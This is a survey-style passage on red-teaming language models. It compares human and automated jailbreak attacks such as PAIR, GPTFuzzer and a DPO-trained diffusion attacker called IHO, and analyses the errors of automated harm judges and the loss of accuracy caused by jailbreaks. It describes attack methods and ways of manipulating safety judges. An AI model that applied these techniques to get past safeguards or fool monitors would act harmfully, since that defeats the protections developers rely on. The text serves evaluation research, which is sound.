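People wrote the first attacks, and their work still supplies much of the material for automated ones. For Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, a dataset from 2021, paid writers talked with chatbots and tried to provoke offensive replies. Perez and colleagues compared 2,598 opening questions from the dataset with questions from their own generators. The questions from a generator trained by reinforcement learning with a fairly strong penalty matched the human ones in success and variety.

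But the two sets exposed different weaknesses. About 36% of the human questions were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of the zero-shot questions and at most 19% of those from reinforcement learning. People mostly provoked the chatbot, while the generators often produced polite questions that it answered badly. Of the 100 phrases that Perez and colleagues found most closely associated with offensive replies in their tests, 37 never appeared in the human dataset. Part of this difference may arise because a program can produce far more questions than a group of writers can.

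People also look for a wider range of harms than a toxicity score can measure. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) studied human attacks on language models at Anthropic. A summary by Anthropic groups the attempts by subject. In some, people sought insults and offensive jokes, and in others they asked for private information or for help with identity theft, drug smuggling or violence.

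A person can also change tactics during a conversation, as the crowdworkers who attacked Anthropic's early assistants did. Perez and colleagues tried to imitate this by having Gopher play the user for up to eight messages. They generated 4,000 conversations with each of several methods, one of which copied examples from Bot-Adversarial Dialogue. With every method designed to provoke the chatbot, the share of offensive replies tended to rise during the conversation, and one offensive reply made another more likely, neither of which a single-message test would show.

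Chao and colleagues compared PAIR with ten of the most successful jailbreaks from a public website. The human-written prompts succeeded on an average of 56% of requests with Vicuna, 20% with GPT-3.5 and 3% with GPT-4, well below PAIR's results. But these prompts were used unchanged for every request, and the people who wrote them had no chance to adapt them. People who can adapt their prompts do much better, as Nasr and colleagues confirmed in a competition for human attackers. Programs can also take ideas from people, such as the past-tense rewording that automated attacks had missed, and use them on a large scale. Shelar and Desell describe GPTFuzzer, which automatically varies human jailbreaks and reached success rates above 85% on ChatGPT and Llama 2.

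### Indirect Harmfulness Optimization

*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* tries to combine the strengths of these methods in a single attack, Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO). It sets out six requirements for a standard test:

- **Access:** The attack should need only the target's replies.
- **Transfer:** It should work on models and requests it has not seen before.
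- **Adaptation:** It should use the target's replies to adjust to whatever defence is in place.
- **Applicability:** It should need little manual work and few queries to the target.
- **Efficiency:** It should use little computation in total.
- **Harmfulness:** It should draw out seriously harmful replies, and find more as the tester spends more computation.

PAIR, for instance, needs only black-box access, but someone has to write its instructions by hand, and the attacking model never improves.

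IHO's attacker is LLaDA, a masked diffusion language model with eight billion parameters. Most language models write from left to right, but a masked diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and gradually fills them in, using the text on both sides. The attacker can therefore start with a base request and fill in a prompt that fits it, without handwritten instructions. IHO starts from an existing attack, Inpainting, which uses LLaDA in this way without further training. IHO's prompts are 32 tokens long.

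Training proceeds in cycles. In each one, the attacker writes 15,360 prompts for 60 training requests, or about 256 per request. The target answers them, and a judge called StrongREJECT scores each answer from 0 to 1. For each request, IHO takes the best 3% or so of the prompts, provided they score at least 0.35, and pairs them with the worst. Direct preference optimization then adjusts the attacker to lower the loss

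L = −log σ(β[log(π(p⁺)/π₀(p⁺)) − log(π(p⁻)/π₀(p⁻))]).

Here p⁺ and p⁻ are the better and worse prompts in a pair, π and π₀ are the probabilities that the current and original attackers assign to them, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Before training, the two attackers are identical, so the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the better prompt and halves that of the worse one, the bracket becomes log 4. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.626.

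The low threshold of 0.35 lets the attacker learn from partial successes. The next cycle starts with the improved attacker, which can succeed on requests where the previous one failed.

The researchers used the 100 JailbreakBench requests, training on 60 and holding back 40. They allowed nearly every attack 512 replies per request and counted a success if at least one reply scored above 0.8. The table compares IHO with the best result from seven other set-ups, including versions of GCG, PAIR, Best-of-N, Inpainting and Jailbreak-R1, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning.

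| Target | Best rival, training requests | IHO, training requests | Best rival, held-out requests | IHO, held-out requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 85% | 88% | 80% | 90% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92% | 87% | 88% | 97% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B with filter | 38% | 55% | 55% | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B | 73% | 73% | 72% | 80% |
| Circuit breakers | 32% | 62% | 25% | 72% |
| Circuit breakers with filter | 13% | 35% | 20% | 57% |
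| Latent adversarial training | 22% | 55% | 38% | 45% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 42% | 57% | 45% | 53% |

The two kinds of adversarial training teach a model to stay harmless while something disturbs its internal values. IHO's advantage was small on the undefended models and much larger on most of the defended ones. IHO did better on the held-out requests than on the training requests in six of the eight cases, which the researchers attribute partly to the held-out requests being easier. There were only 40 held-out requests, so a gap of seven or eight percentage points amounts to three requests.

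The comparison was less even than the equal budgets suggest. The 512 replies appear to cover only the final test, and six training cycles at the published settings would add about 1,500 replies for each training request. The larger version of PAIR also ran 512 separate conversations of one round each, so its attacker could not revise its prompts. Best-of-N, which broke circuit breakers on 52% of requests in the tests by Hughes and colleagues, succeeded on only 5% of the training requests here, with a twentieth of the attempts and a stricter definition of success.

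IHO also worked on GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial reasoning model with an undisclosed filter. With 128 attempts per request, the untrained Inpainting attack reached a success rate of 27.5% and Jailbreak-R1 reached 22.5%. An IHO attacker trained on GLM reached 85%, and one trained only on Qwen 2.5 32B reached 92.5%. The researchers suggest that training on Qwen worked better because Qwen complied more often, which gave the attacker more successes to learn from. Transfer was weaker between models with very different levels of robustness. The researchers had also planned to test an OpenAI model, but OpenAI suspended their account during preliminary experiments, even though they had a research grant for red teaming.

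To check that IHO had not merely learned to exploit StrongREJECT's errors, the researchers rescored the held-out replies with the HarmBench judge. IHO still matched or beat Inpainting on every target, but on the model with circuit breakers its lead shrank from 47 percentage points to 10. Some of the improvement on that model may therefore be specific to the judge that guided the training.

One of the researchers also read samples of the replies that StrongREJECT had scored above 0.8, without knowing which attack or defence had produced them. The share that were truly harmful gives an estimate of the attack's precision, p. If the judge flagged K replies to a request, the chance that at least one was a real success is

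1 − (1 − p)^K,

assuming that its mistakes are independent. With a precision of 0.4 and two flagged replies, for example, the chance is 64%. Averaging this over all requests gives a corrected success rate.

The judge's largest known error was for Inpainting against circuit breakers, where it reported a success rate of 36.7%. The researcher read all 65 flagged replies and found a true rate of 11.7%, so the judge's figure was 213% too high. IHO's rates also fell after correction, most sharply against circuit breakers, but they remained clearly above Inpainting's. These corrections rest on the labels of one person, who helped to develop the attack.

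## Judging whether a response is harmful

Every success rate in the previous sections depends on a judge, and a bad judge can change a result more than a better attack would. In the human check that accompanied IHO, for example, one attack succeeded only about a third as often as the judge had reported. Judges range from word lists to language models with detailed instructions, and each kind tends to make its own mistakes.

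### Precision and recall

A judge can make two kinds of mistake. It can flag a harmless reply as harmful (a false positive), or it can miss a harmful one (a false negative). Suppose a tester collects 1,000 replies from the bakery's assistant, and people who read them all find that 100 give away the biscuit recipe. An automated judge flags 225 replies, of which 90 contain the recipe. Four figures describe its performance:

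- Recall, also called the true positive rate (TPR), is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags: 90 out of 100, or 90%.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless replies that it flags: 135 out of 900, or 15%.
- Precision is the share of flagged replies that are harmful: 90 out of 225, or 40%.
- Accuracy is the share of all replies that it classifies correctly: 855 out of 1,000, or 85.5%.

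Most of the successes the judge reports are false, even though it classifies most replies correctly. Harmless replies outnumber harmful ones nine to one, so even a modest error rate on the harmless ones produces more false alarms than there are real successes. If all the replies come from one attack, the judge's precision is the share of that attack's reported successes that are real.

### Word lists and toxicity classifiers

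The simplest judge checks a response for words from a list. Carlini and colleagues used this method in their toxicity experiment, where it worked fairly well because the attack's goal was to make the model produce a particular word. A word list typically fails because it ignores context. If the bakery's list contains "butter", the judge flags a reply such as "I can't tell you how much butter we use". The judge also misses any insult made up of ordinary words.

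Toxicity classifiers score the whole text. The best known is Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit. *How Toxic Can You Get?* describes its six scores, each between 0 and 1, for severe toxicity, insults, profanity, attacks on identity, threats and sexually explicit content. A text can belong to several categories, so the scores need not add up to 1, and the tester has to decide how to combine them. According to *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (2025), a survey of jailbreak research, testers usually treat a score above 0.7 as clearly harmful and one below 0.3 as benign. Suppose a reply scores 0.9 for insults and 0.06 in each of the other five categories. It is clearly harmful by its maximum score, 0.9, but benign by its average, 0.2.

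Perspective typically errs by reacting to vocabulary. *Whispering Experts* (2024) cites earlier studies that found it often raises false alarms and is highly sensitive to swearwords and words for social groups. The 2025 survey adds that Perspective struggles with sarcasm and metaphor and tends to give longer texts lower scores. Perspective also misses dangerous help that is politely worded.

Perspective's scores have also changed over time. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) reports that when researchers rescored the model outputs that Gehman and colleagues had collected in 2020, the newer version of Perspective rated the same texts as less toxic. Anyone who compared a new model's scores with the published ones could therefore have mistaken a change in the classifier for progress in safety. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and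 Transition Period*, the service will close on 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to a replacement. After that date, nobody will be able to score new replies with Perspective.

### Absence of a refusal

Another simple judge searches for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. Its typical mistake is to count gibberish or an irrelevant answer as a success. It also counts an attack as failed when the reply begins with an apology but then answers the request. Jiang, Li and colleagues found in *SceneJailEval* that more sophisticated judges, including one based on GPT-4, also misclassified such replies.

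The measured success rate also depends on where the software cuts off the reply. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, found that changing the number of tokens generated could change the success rate by up to 30% when the judge looked for refusal phrases. A longer reply has more room for such a phrase. Earlier papers had not used a standard length, so Mazeika and colleagues considered comparisons between those papers effectively meaningless and fixed the length at 512 tokens for their own benchmark.

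### Fine-tuned classifiers

Mazeika and colleagues also fine-tuned their own judge from Llama 2 13B to decide whether a reply is an example of a described behaviour. Unlike a toxicity classifier, this judge compares the reply with the request. For requests to reproduce copyrighted text, they used a separate program that detects copied passages by hashing, which turns each stretch of text into a short code that is easy to compare.

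They proposed three tests that any judge should pass before researchers rely on it. The first uses replies that refuse and then comply anyway, which in the bakery example might be an apology followed by the full recipe. The second uses random harmless paragraphs, which might include one about bicycles. The third uses harmful replies to a different request, which might be the secret recipe for a cake. Many judges in use at the time did badly on these tests.

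The HarmBench classifier typically errs by accepting answers that are relevant but incomplete. On 330 replies that Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) labelled for *JailMeter*, it found 85% of the successful jailbreaks, but its precision was 53%. They counted a reply as successful only if it was complete, clear and relevant, so nearly half of the replies the classifier flagged failed at least one of these criteria.

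### Scoring with a rubric

A rubric breaks the verdict into separate questions. The best-known example is StrongREJECT, which Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. A language model receives the base request, the reply and the rubric. It decides whether the reply is a refusal (r = 1) or not (r = 0), and rates how specific (s) and how convincing (c) the reply is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling the two ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is their average, or zero for a refusal:

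score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2)/8.

Suppose the bakery's assistant lists the ingredients without quantities, and the judge gives the reply 2 for being specific and 4 for being convincing. The score is (2 + 4 − 2)/8 = 0.5. If only scores above 0.5 count as successes, this reply does not count. Someone who forgot to rescale the ratings and divided their sum by 10 would get 0.6 and count it as a success.

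StrongREJECT comes in two versions. One is a set of instructions for any capable language model, which Souly and colleagues used with GPT-4o-mini. The other is a small model, Gemma 2B, which they fine-tuned on about 15,000 replies that the first version had scored.

To test both versions, they paid five people to rate 1,361 replies from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully jailbroken), and took the median rating for each. The replies came from four models under 17 kinds of jailbreak. One of the models, Dolphin, had no safety training, which ensured that some replies would be truly harmful. The table shows how far each judge's scores were from the human ratings.

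| Judge | Average difference from human ratings | Average size of error, all replies | Average size of error, replies people rated above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal phrase | +0.48 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | −0.16 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| StrongREJECT, fine-tuned | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| StrongREJECT, rubric | +0.01 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

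The moderation service missed most of the harm: on replies that people considered at least partly harmful, it was off by 0.76 on average. Its figure in the second column looks reasonable only because most replies were harmless and it seldom flagged anything.

Rubric judges typically err by giving credit for detail and confidence in a reply that avoids the request. StrongREJECT makes this more likely by instructing the judge to choose the higher rating when in doubt. A language model may also refuse to rate harmful text, as the 2025 survey notes, which leaves the tester with missing scores.

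One rubric may not suit every kind of harm. Jiang and colleagues point out that a reply's accuracy matters when it gives instructions but is irrelevant when it is hate speech, so they wrote separate criteria for 14 types of request. Some of these criteria depend on the user's location. For example, advice on setting up a cryptocurrency exchange may be lawful in Japan but not in mainland China.

### How judge errors change the success rate

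Let a be the true success rate, meaning the probability that a reply is harmful. A judge can flag a reply in two ways. The reply may be harmful and the judge may recognise it, which has probability TPR × a. Or it may be harmless and the judge may flag it by mistake, which has probability FPR × (1 − a). Adding the two gives the rate that the tester should expect to report:

expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a).

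For the bakery's judge, a = 0.10, TPR = 0.90 and FPR = 0.15. The expected rate is 0.09 + 0.135 = 0.225, more than twice the true rate. Only the first term comes from real successes, so precision is 0.09/0.225 = 40%.

Precision depends on the target model as well as the judge. If half the replies were harmful, the same judge would flag 52.5% of them as harmful, with a precision of 86%. If none were harmful, it would still flag 15%, all of them false alarms. As models become safer, a judge with a fixed error rate becomes less useful, because a growing share of the replies it flags are false alarms.

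In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) use this formula to show why a judge that is equally accurate on two models doesn't make them comparable. In their example, half of each model's replies are harmful, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's replies correctly. Yet the expected measured success rate is 46% for one model and 60% for the other. The table shows the error rates that produce these figures.

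| | True rate | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 76% | 16% | 80% | 46% |
| Model B | 50% | 90% | 30% | 80% | 60% |

For model A, the judge mislabels more harmful replies as harmless than harmless replies as harmful, so the measured success rate is too low. For model B, it does the opposite, so the rate is too high. Accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of mistake, so a tester who knew only the judge's accuracy would conclude that model B was less safe, when the two models are equally safe.

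Such differences occur in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge both often flagged a harmless way that Claude 2.1 responded, a mistake they rarely made with other models. Attacks can cause similar differences. A nonsense suffix may make the target model produce strange text that a judge wasn't trained to recognise. One classifier flagged replies that contained only an end marker, until the researchers filtered them out.

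The formula applies to one reply per request. With more attempts, a judge is more likely to raise at least one false alarm. If it wrongly flags a share f of harmless replies, and its mistakes are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in K harmless replies is 1 − (1 − f)^K. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies. With 50 attempts per request, the measured success rate would be 39.5% even if the model never said anything harmful.

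### The same attack in first and last place

In an October 2026 study, Nguyen and colleagues also measured how much the choice of judge matters. They ran eight attacks on three small open models, Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen3, with 50 requests each. They used three judges: a search for refusal phrases, a classifier fine-tuned on human preferences, and the larger Qwen3-30B with StrongREJECT's rubric. The table shows average success rates for six of the attacks.

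| Attack | No refusal phrase | Fine-tuned classifier | Rubric judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Repeated rewording | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Fiction within fiction | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

The low-resource-language attack translates the request into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, languages with relatively little training text available, and translates the replies back into English. It ranked first among the eight attacks when refusal phrases were used to judge the responses, succeeding in 144 of 150 cases, but ranked last with the rubric judge, succeeding in 4.

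When the researchers read Vicuna's final replies, they found that 31 of the 50 only translated the request. If a user asked the bakery's assistant in Zulu for its biscuit recipe, an equivalent reply would be "Give me the recipe for your biscuits", which contains neither a refusal phrase nor a recipe. Similarly, when Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce a published success rate of 43% for Scots Gaelic on GPT-4, the replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

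The judges also disagreed in the other direction. The classifier found no successes for an attack that wraps the request in layers of science fiction, while the rubric judge found 56 in 150 cases. The researchers don't know which judge was right, because they had no human labels for these replies. The classifier may have missed harmful content in the stories, or the rubric judge may have rated colourful storytelling as specific and convincing.

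Persuasion ranked seventh when attacks were scored by checking for refusal phrases and first when they were scored with the rubric, under which it was rated successful on all 50 requests to Vicuna. But the researchers used Qwen3-30B both to write the persuasive prompts and to judge the replies, and they acknowledge that this overlap could have affected the results. Reading Vicuna's translations gave direct evidence that checking for refusal phrases overstated the success of the language attack, but the rubric judge's ranking of the other attacks is much less certain.

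### Judges tested on flagged replies

The largest human check so far is *A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026), which used 100 HarmBench requests to attack four open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The attacks were repeated plain requests, GCG, the REINFORCE version of GCG, PAIR and Best-of-N. The fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT scored the replies, and people labelled those that scored above 0.5.

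Of the 6,642 labels, the researchers supplied 2,370, and paid labellers who had passed a ten-question quiz supplied the rest. The researchers checked 90 of the paid assignments and agreed with 95% of the decisions on whether a reply was harmful. The labellers counted willing but incorrect answers as harmful, so the results don't depend on a strict standard of factual accuracy.

StrongREJECT flagged 6,642 replies as harmful, but people judged only 1,437 of them harmful and the other 5,205 harmless, so its precision on this set was about 22%. The paper attaches its percentages to the wrong groups, but the counts are consistent with its statement that the lowest label, which was for explicit refusals, was the most common. Many of the false alarms were therefore not borderline cases.

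The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these replies, chosen so that half of those for each combination of model and attack were harmful. On average, the judges did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing, and their accuracy varied with the model. The HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to plain requests and up to 58% of the larger Gemma model's.

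A different threshold wouldn't have solved the problem. Researchers often test a judge without fixing a threshold by computing the probability that it scores a randomly chosen harmful reply higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. This probability is 1 for a perfect judge and 0.5 for a random one. For a judge called JailJudge, it was between 0.48 and 0.64 on replies from Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the attack.

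The errors changed the ranking of attacks. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate, but it had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision on that attack's replies. Best-of-N can make up to 10,000 attempts per request, which creates many chances for a false positive. Hughes and colleagues avoided this problem in their own tests of Best-of-N by reading every flagged reply, so the result doesn't apply to their figures.

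### Why a vote among judges doesn't help much

If judges made independent mistakes, a tester could combine several and trust their majority. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested this idea with a score for agreement. If a fraction p of the judges flag a reply, the score is

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The agreement score is 1 when all the judges agree and 0 when they split evenly. With four judges and a vote of three to one, it is about 0.19. For several requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong.

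A further test showed that judges often make the same mistakes. Judges with an overall accuracy of 51–59% were right only 17–30% of the time on replies that all the other judges had misclassified. If their mistakes had been independent, their accuracy on these replies would have stayed about the same. The researchers collected 971 difficult replies as a test for future judges. They also identified 41 requests for which existing judges are more reliable, with an average accuracy of 70%. Limiting a test to those requests reduces judge error but leaves out kinds of harm that are hard to recognise.

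### How far the coin-flip result extends

The main caveat is that people labelled only replies that StrongREJECT had already flagged. Most attempts end in an obvious refusal, and any reasonable judge would classify most of those correctly. Leaving them out makes the remaining task much harder, particularly if judges tend to make the same mistakes. The near-chance accuracy therefore applies only to a difficult selection of the replies a model writes under attack, and the study can't show how many harmful replies StrongREJECT missed.

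This selection helps explain why the study's results were much worse than those Souly and colleagues reported for StrongREJECT. They scored a broad mixture of replies, including many from a model without safety training. The same judge can do well in one study and poorly in another because its precision depends on the share of replies that are harmful. For example, a judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.03 has a precision of 97% if half the replies are harmful. Its precision falls to 23% if 1% are harmful, as might happen when an attack makes thousands of attempts against a resistant model.

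The finding is still relevant despite the caveat, because the flagged replies are the ones that a tester using StrongREJECT would report as successes. They are therefore the right replies to label when measuring the precision of an attack. The study is much weaker evidence about how the other four judges would perform if testers used them to score every reply from the start.

### Exploiting the judge

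An attack can exploit a judge's errors without anyone intending it. Best-of-N stops at the first reply that the judge flags, whether or not the reply is harmful, so making many attempts gives the judge more chances to err. Attacks that optimise the judge's score, such as the REINFORCE version of GCG, may also end up optimising for its errors.

The evidence for this second kind of exploitation is mixed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tracked several attacks as their searches progressed and found that human ratings of the replies didn't rise. But the judges' scores didn't rise consistently either, and they should have if the searches were learning to exploit the judges. The study looked only at replies that had already passed StrongREJECT's threshold, which could hide changes in both directions.

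Judges can be deliberately manipulated. In studies the paper cites, adding an apology to the start of a reply shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%, and optimised text made some judges classify every harmful reply as safe. The target model can also mislead a judge by producing a reply that sounds harmful but is deliberately useless.

Mazeika and colleagues found that several earlier papers had measured an attack's success with the same score the attack optimised. They recommended using a separate judge for the final count of successes, and they reserved some requests for testing. A second judge reduces the risk of counting attacks that only exploit a judge's mistakes, but does not eliminate it, because judges share mistakes.

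### Better judges

Some newer judges do much better on human-labelled data. JailMeter (Huang et al., 2026) first divides a reply into short pieces and extracts those that relate to the base request, to remove material that could distract the judge. Two language-model agents then rate the extract, one for relevance and one for conciseness, and JailMeter revises it until the combined rating stops improving. A final agent decides whether the extract answers the request completely.

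In the bakery example, a reply might open with a long pirate story and also include an allergy warning and two lines of the recipe. JailMeter would try to reduce the reply to those two lines, then check whether they amount to the recipe.

Huang and colleagues tested their method on 330 replies from GPT-4o-mini, excluding any that contained refusal phrases. They had labelled 73 of these as successful jailbreaks.

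| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailMeter | 97.3% | 93.2% | 94.5% |
| StrongREJECT with GPT-4o-mini | 80.9% | 69.2% | 25.7% |
| HarmBench classifier | 80.3% | 53.5% | 84.9% |
| Refusal phrases, then Llama Guard | 77.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| JailbreakRadar | 29.1% | 23.6% | 98.6% |

Llama Guard detected none of the successful jailbreaks, yet its accuracy was 77.9% because 257 of the 330 replies were failed jailbreaks. JailbreakRadar flagged almost every reply, so it detected nearly all of the successful ones.

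JailMeter's figures correspond to 69 correct detections and five false alarms, an FPR of about 2%. That rate is far better than its rivals', but if only 1% of replies were harmful, the same error rates would mean that only about one-third of the replies it flagged were harmful. The test also used a single target model, and the team that built the judge wrote the labels. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that attacks aimed at the judge itself could mislead JailMeter.

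An independent comparison gave a different ranking. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges in September on JailMeter's 330 replies and on another 400 from four models. Five ran on the same language model, a version of Qwen that doesn't refuse to read harmful text, and the sixth was the HarmBench classifier.

A judge called JADES was the most accurate on both datasets, at 92.3% on the 400 replies and 95.2% on the 330. It splits a request into smaller questions and gives each a weight. For the recipe, these might be the ingredients (0.4), the quantities (0.4) and the oven temperature (0.2). A reply that fully answers the first, leaves out the second and half answers the third scores 0.4 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.5. StrongREJECT came second and HarmBench third. JailMeter did worse than all three on its own dataset.

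StrongREJECT's accuracy on the 330 replies was 93.0% in Mu's test and 80.9% in the test by Huang and colleagues. The replies, labels and rubric were the same, so the difference probably comes mainly from the language model that applied the rubric, or from its settings. A claim about a rubric judge's accuracy therefore means little unless it names the model used.

Mu's comparison is limited to English replies, and the 400-reply dataset came from the team that developed JADES. A judge that performs well on one dataset may also perform worse on another. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, a GPT-4 judge had 97% precision and 76% recall on their own data, so it missed many harmful replies. On a different dataset it had 68% precision and 98% recall, so it raised many false alarms. The 2026 results show that better judges are possible, but testers can't infer from those results how precise any of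 these judges will be on a new attack or model.

### Estimating precision for each attack and model

A tester can find out by having people label a sample of the replies. Nguyen et al. and Chouldechova et al. both recommend checking judges against human labels and examining the errors separately for each attack. The following procedure applies their advice to precision.

1. Define success before anyone reads the replies. The definition should state, for example, whether half a recipe counts.
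2. Save every reply along with its judge score, the base request, the attack and the model. Record the exact version of the judge and its threshold.
3. For each combination of attack and model, draw a random sample of the flagged replies. Replies to the same request tend to resemble one another, so take no more than one per request if there are enough requests.
4. Give at least two people the base request and the reply, without the attack prompt, the judge's score or the names of the attack and model. Measure how often they agree, and have a third person settle disagreements.
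5. Divide the number of truly harmful replies by the number in the sample. This is the estimated precision, p.
6. Label a random sample of unflagged replies too, and calculate the share m that are harmful.

If R is the reported success rate for single replies, the corrected rate is

a = R × p + (1 − R) × m.

In the bakery's test, R = 0.225 and p = 0.40, so the first term is 0.09. Of the 775 replies that the judge didn't flag, 10 contained the recipe, so m is about 0.013 and the second term is 0.01. The two terms add up to the true rate of 10%. A tester who skips step 6 gets 9%, which is close here, but the estimate would be far too low if the judge missed most harmful replies.

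A larger sample gives a more precise estimate. If 40 of 100 sampled replies are harmful, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points. With 400 replies and the same share harmful, it is about 5. Harmful replies are rare among the unflagged ones, so a small sample of those may contain none. If 100 sampled unflagged replies are all harmless, the true share of harmful ones could still be as high as about 3%, which would raise the bakery's corrected rate by as much as 2.3 percentage points.

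Testers may also want to label replies on which two judges disagree, since these reveal mistakes quickly. They should keep these labels out of the estimate of p, because the replies aren't a random sample.

Testers should not pool the samples from different attacks. Suppose attack A has a reported rate of 40% and a precision of 30%, while attack B has a reported rate of 25% and a precision of 80%. Ignoring missed replies, A truly succeeds 12% of the time and B 20%. If the tester applied one average precision to both, A would still appear stronger.

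## Whether the elicited content is accurate and usable

A tester who calls an attack successful may mean that the model stopped refusing, that it answered the request, or that it answered correctly enough to help someone do harm. Suppose an attacker sends the bakery's assistant 100 disguised requests for its biscuit recipe. The assistant refuses 20, answers another 20 with general remarks about baking, and gives a recipe for the remaining 60, but only 15 of those recipes would produce the bakery's biscuits. A search for refusal phrases would give a success rate of 80%, a judge that checks for an answer would give 60%, and a baker who tried the recipes would give 15%.

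Which figure matters depends on the kind of harm. An insult can do harm whether or not it is accurate, so when testing for toxic language, the tester only needs to know whether the reply contains it. Disinformation is similar, because a false claim may be what the user wanted. With dangerous instructions, the harm comes from what someone does after reading the reply, so a wrong quantity or a missing step can make the answer useless.

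### Do jailbreaks make a model less able?

When a safety-trained model gives a poor answer to a jailbreak, it may still be partly refusing, or the attack may have impaired its ability to answer. Souly and colleagues distinguished between these explanations in 2024 with two experiments on 37 jailbreaks.

In the first experiment, the researchers applied each jailbreak to 313 forbidden requests and sent them to Dolphin, a model without safety training. Dolphin answers such requests even without a jailbreak, so if one jailbreak produces worse answers than another, it must have reduced the model's ability more. In the second experiment, they applied the jailbreaks to 171 harmless multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test covering 57 subjects, and sent them to GPT-4o. GPT-4o has no reason to refuse these questions, and their correct answers are known.

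The researchers also measured how often each jailbreak prevented refusals in three safety-trained models. In both experiments, jailbreaks that prevented more refusals tended to reduce answer quality more. This helps explain why many attacks with high published success rates scored poorly on the StrongREJECT rubric. Only six methods averaged above 0.3 out of 1 on GPT-4o, and the best averaged 0.74. But an attacker who tried every method and kept the best reply to each request would have averaged 0.95.

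Part of the correlation may come from how the researchers measured refusals. They searched for refusal phrases, so a jailbreak that garbled the model's replies would seem both to prevent refusals and to reduce the model's ability.

### The jailbreak tax

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss of ability under real attacks. Few people can tell whether an answer to a dangerous request is correct, so the researchers made models refuse questions that are easy to mark. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, 1,000 school mathematics problems, and competition mathematics at several levels of difficulty. They produced the refusals in three ways:

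- **Instruction:** A system prompt, which is a developer's text at the start of the conversation, told the model not to answer questions on the topic. Llama 3.1 70B then refused 99.6% of the school mathematics problems.
- **Fine-tuning:** The researchers trained the model on examples of refusals. The same model then refused 95.5%.
- **Rewording:** A language model rewrote the school problems to mention bombs or smuggling without changing the arithmetic. Claude 3.5 Haiku's own safety training made it refuse 92.8% of these problems, which the researchers called EvilMath.

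Strange wording could itself make a problem harder. To control for this, the researchers wrote a matching set of problems about unicorns and magic potions, and kept an EvilMath problem only if the model could solve its unicorn version.

They then ran eight attacks and marked the answers. If B is the original model's accuracy and J is the attacked model's accuracy on the questions it answers, then

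jailbreak tax = (B − J)/B.

Refusals don't count towards J, so an attack can have a low success rate and still have no tax. Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of the school problems, so a tax of 91% means it solved only about 8.5% of the problems it answered after the attack.

The results below are for Llama 3.1 70B with the forbidding instruction.

| Attack | Method | Share of accuracy lost |
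|---|---|---|
| Counter-instruction | Adds a system instruction to answer after all | None in biology or school mathematics |
| Fine-tuning | Retrains the model to answer | Little in either |
| Many-shot | Fills the prompt with up to 200 examples of an assistant answering | Little in either |
| MultiJail | Translates the question into Chinese, Serbian or Swahili | More than 40% on the hardest competition problems |
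| TAP | Revises prompts in a branching search | More than 40% on the hardest competition problems |
| PAIR | Revises prompts in short conversations | Up to 91% in school mathematics; more than 80% on the hardest competition problems |

The counter-instruction restored the model's full accuracy, so the attacks caused the losses, not the forbidding instruction. The size of an attack's loss, or tax, had no clear relation to its success rate. GCG and TAP succeeded about equally often on the school problems but had very different taxes, while many-shot prompting kept the answers accurate but worked on fewer than 20% of the biology questions. Harder problems did not consistently raise the tax. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and TAP both obtained answers more than 99% of the time, and the largest tax for any attack was 26%.

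PAIR may do badly partly because it rewrites the question and can drop a number needed to solve a mathematics problem. To guard against this, Nikolić and colleagues also ran a version of PAIR that told the attacking model to change only the surrounding text, and they gave TAP a similar instruction. TAP still had a large jailbreak tax, which suggests that missing information was not the whole cause, although the attacking model may not always have followed the instruction. In one example from a many-shot attack, the model's reasoning went wrong. It correctly calculated a difference of 20 kilograms in the harmless version of a cargo problem, but after the attack it divided the shipments wrongly and answered 7.

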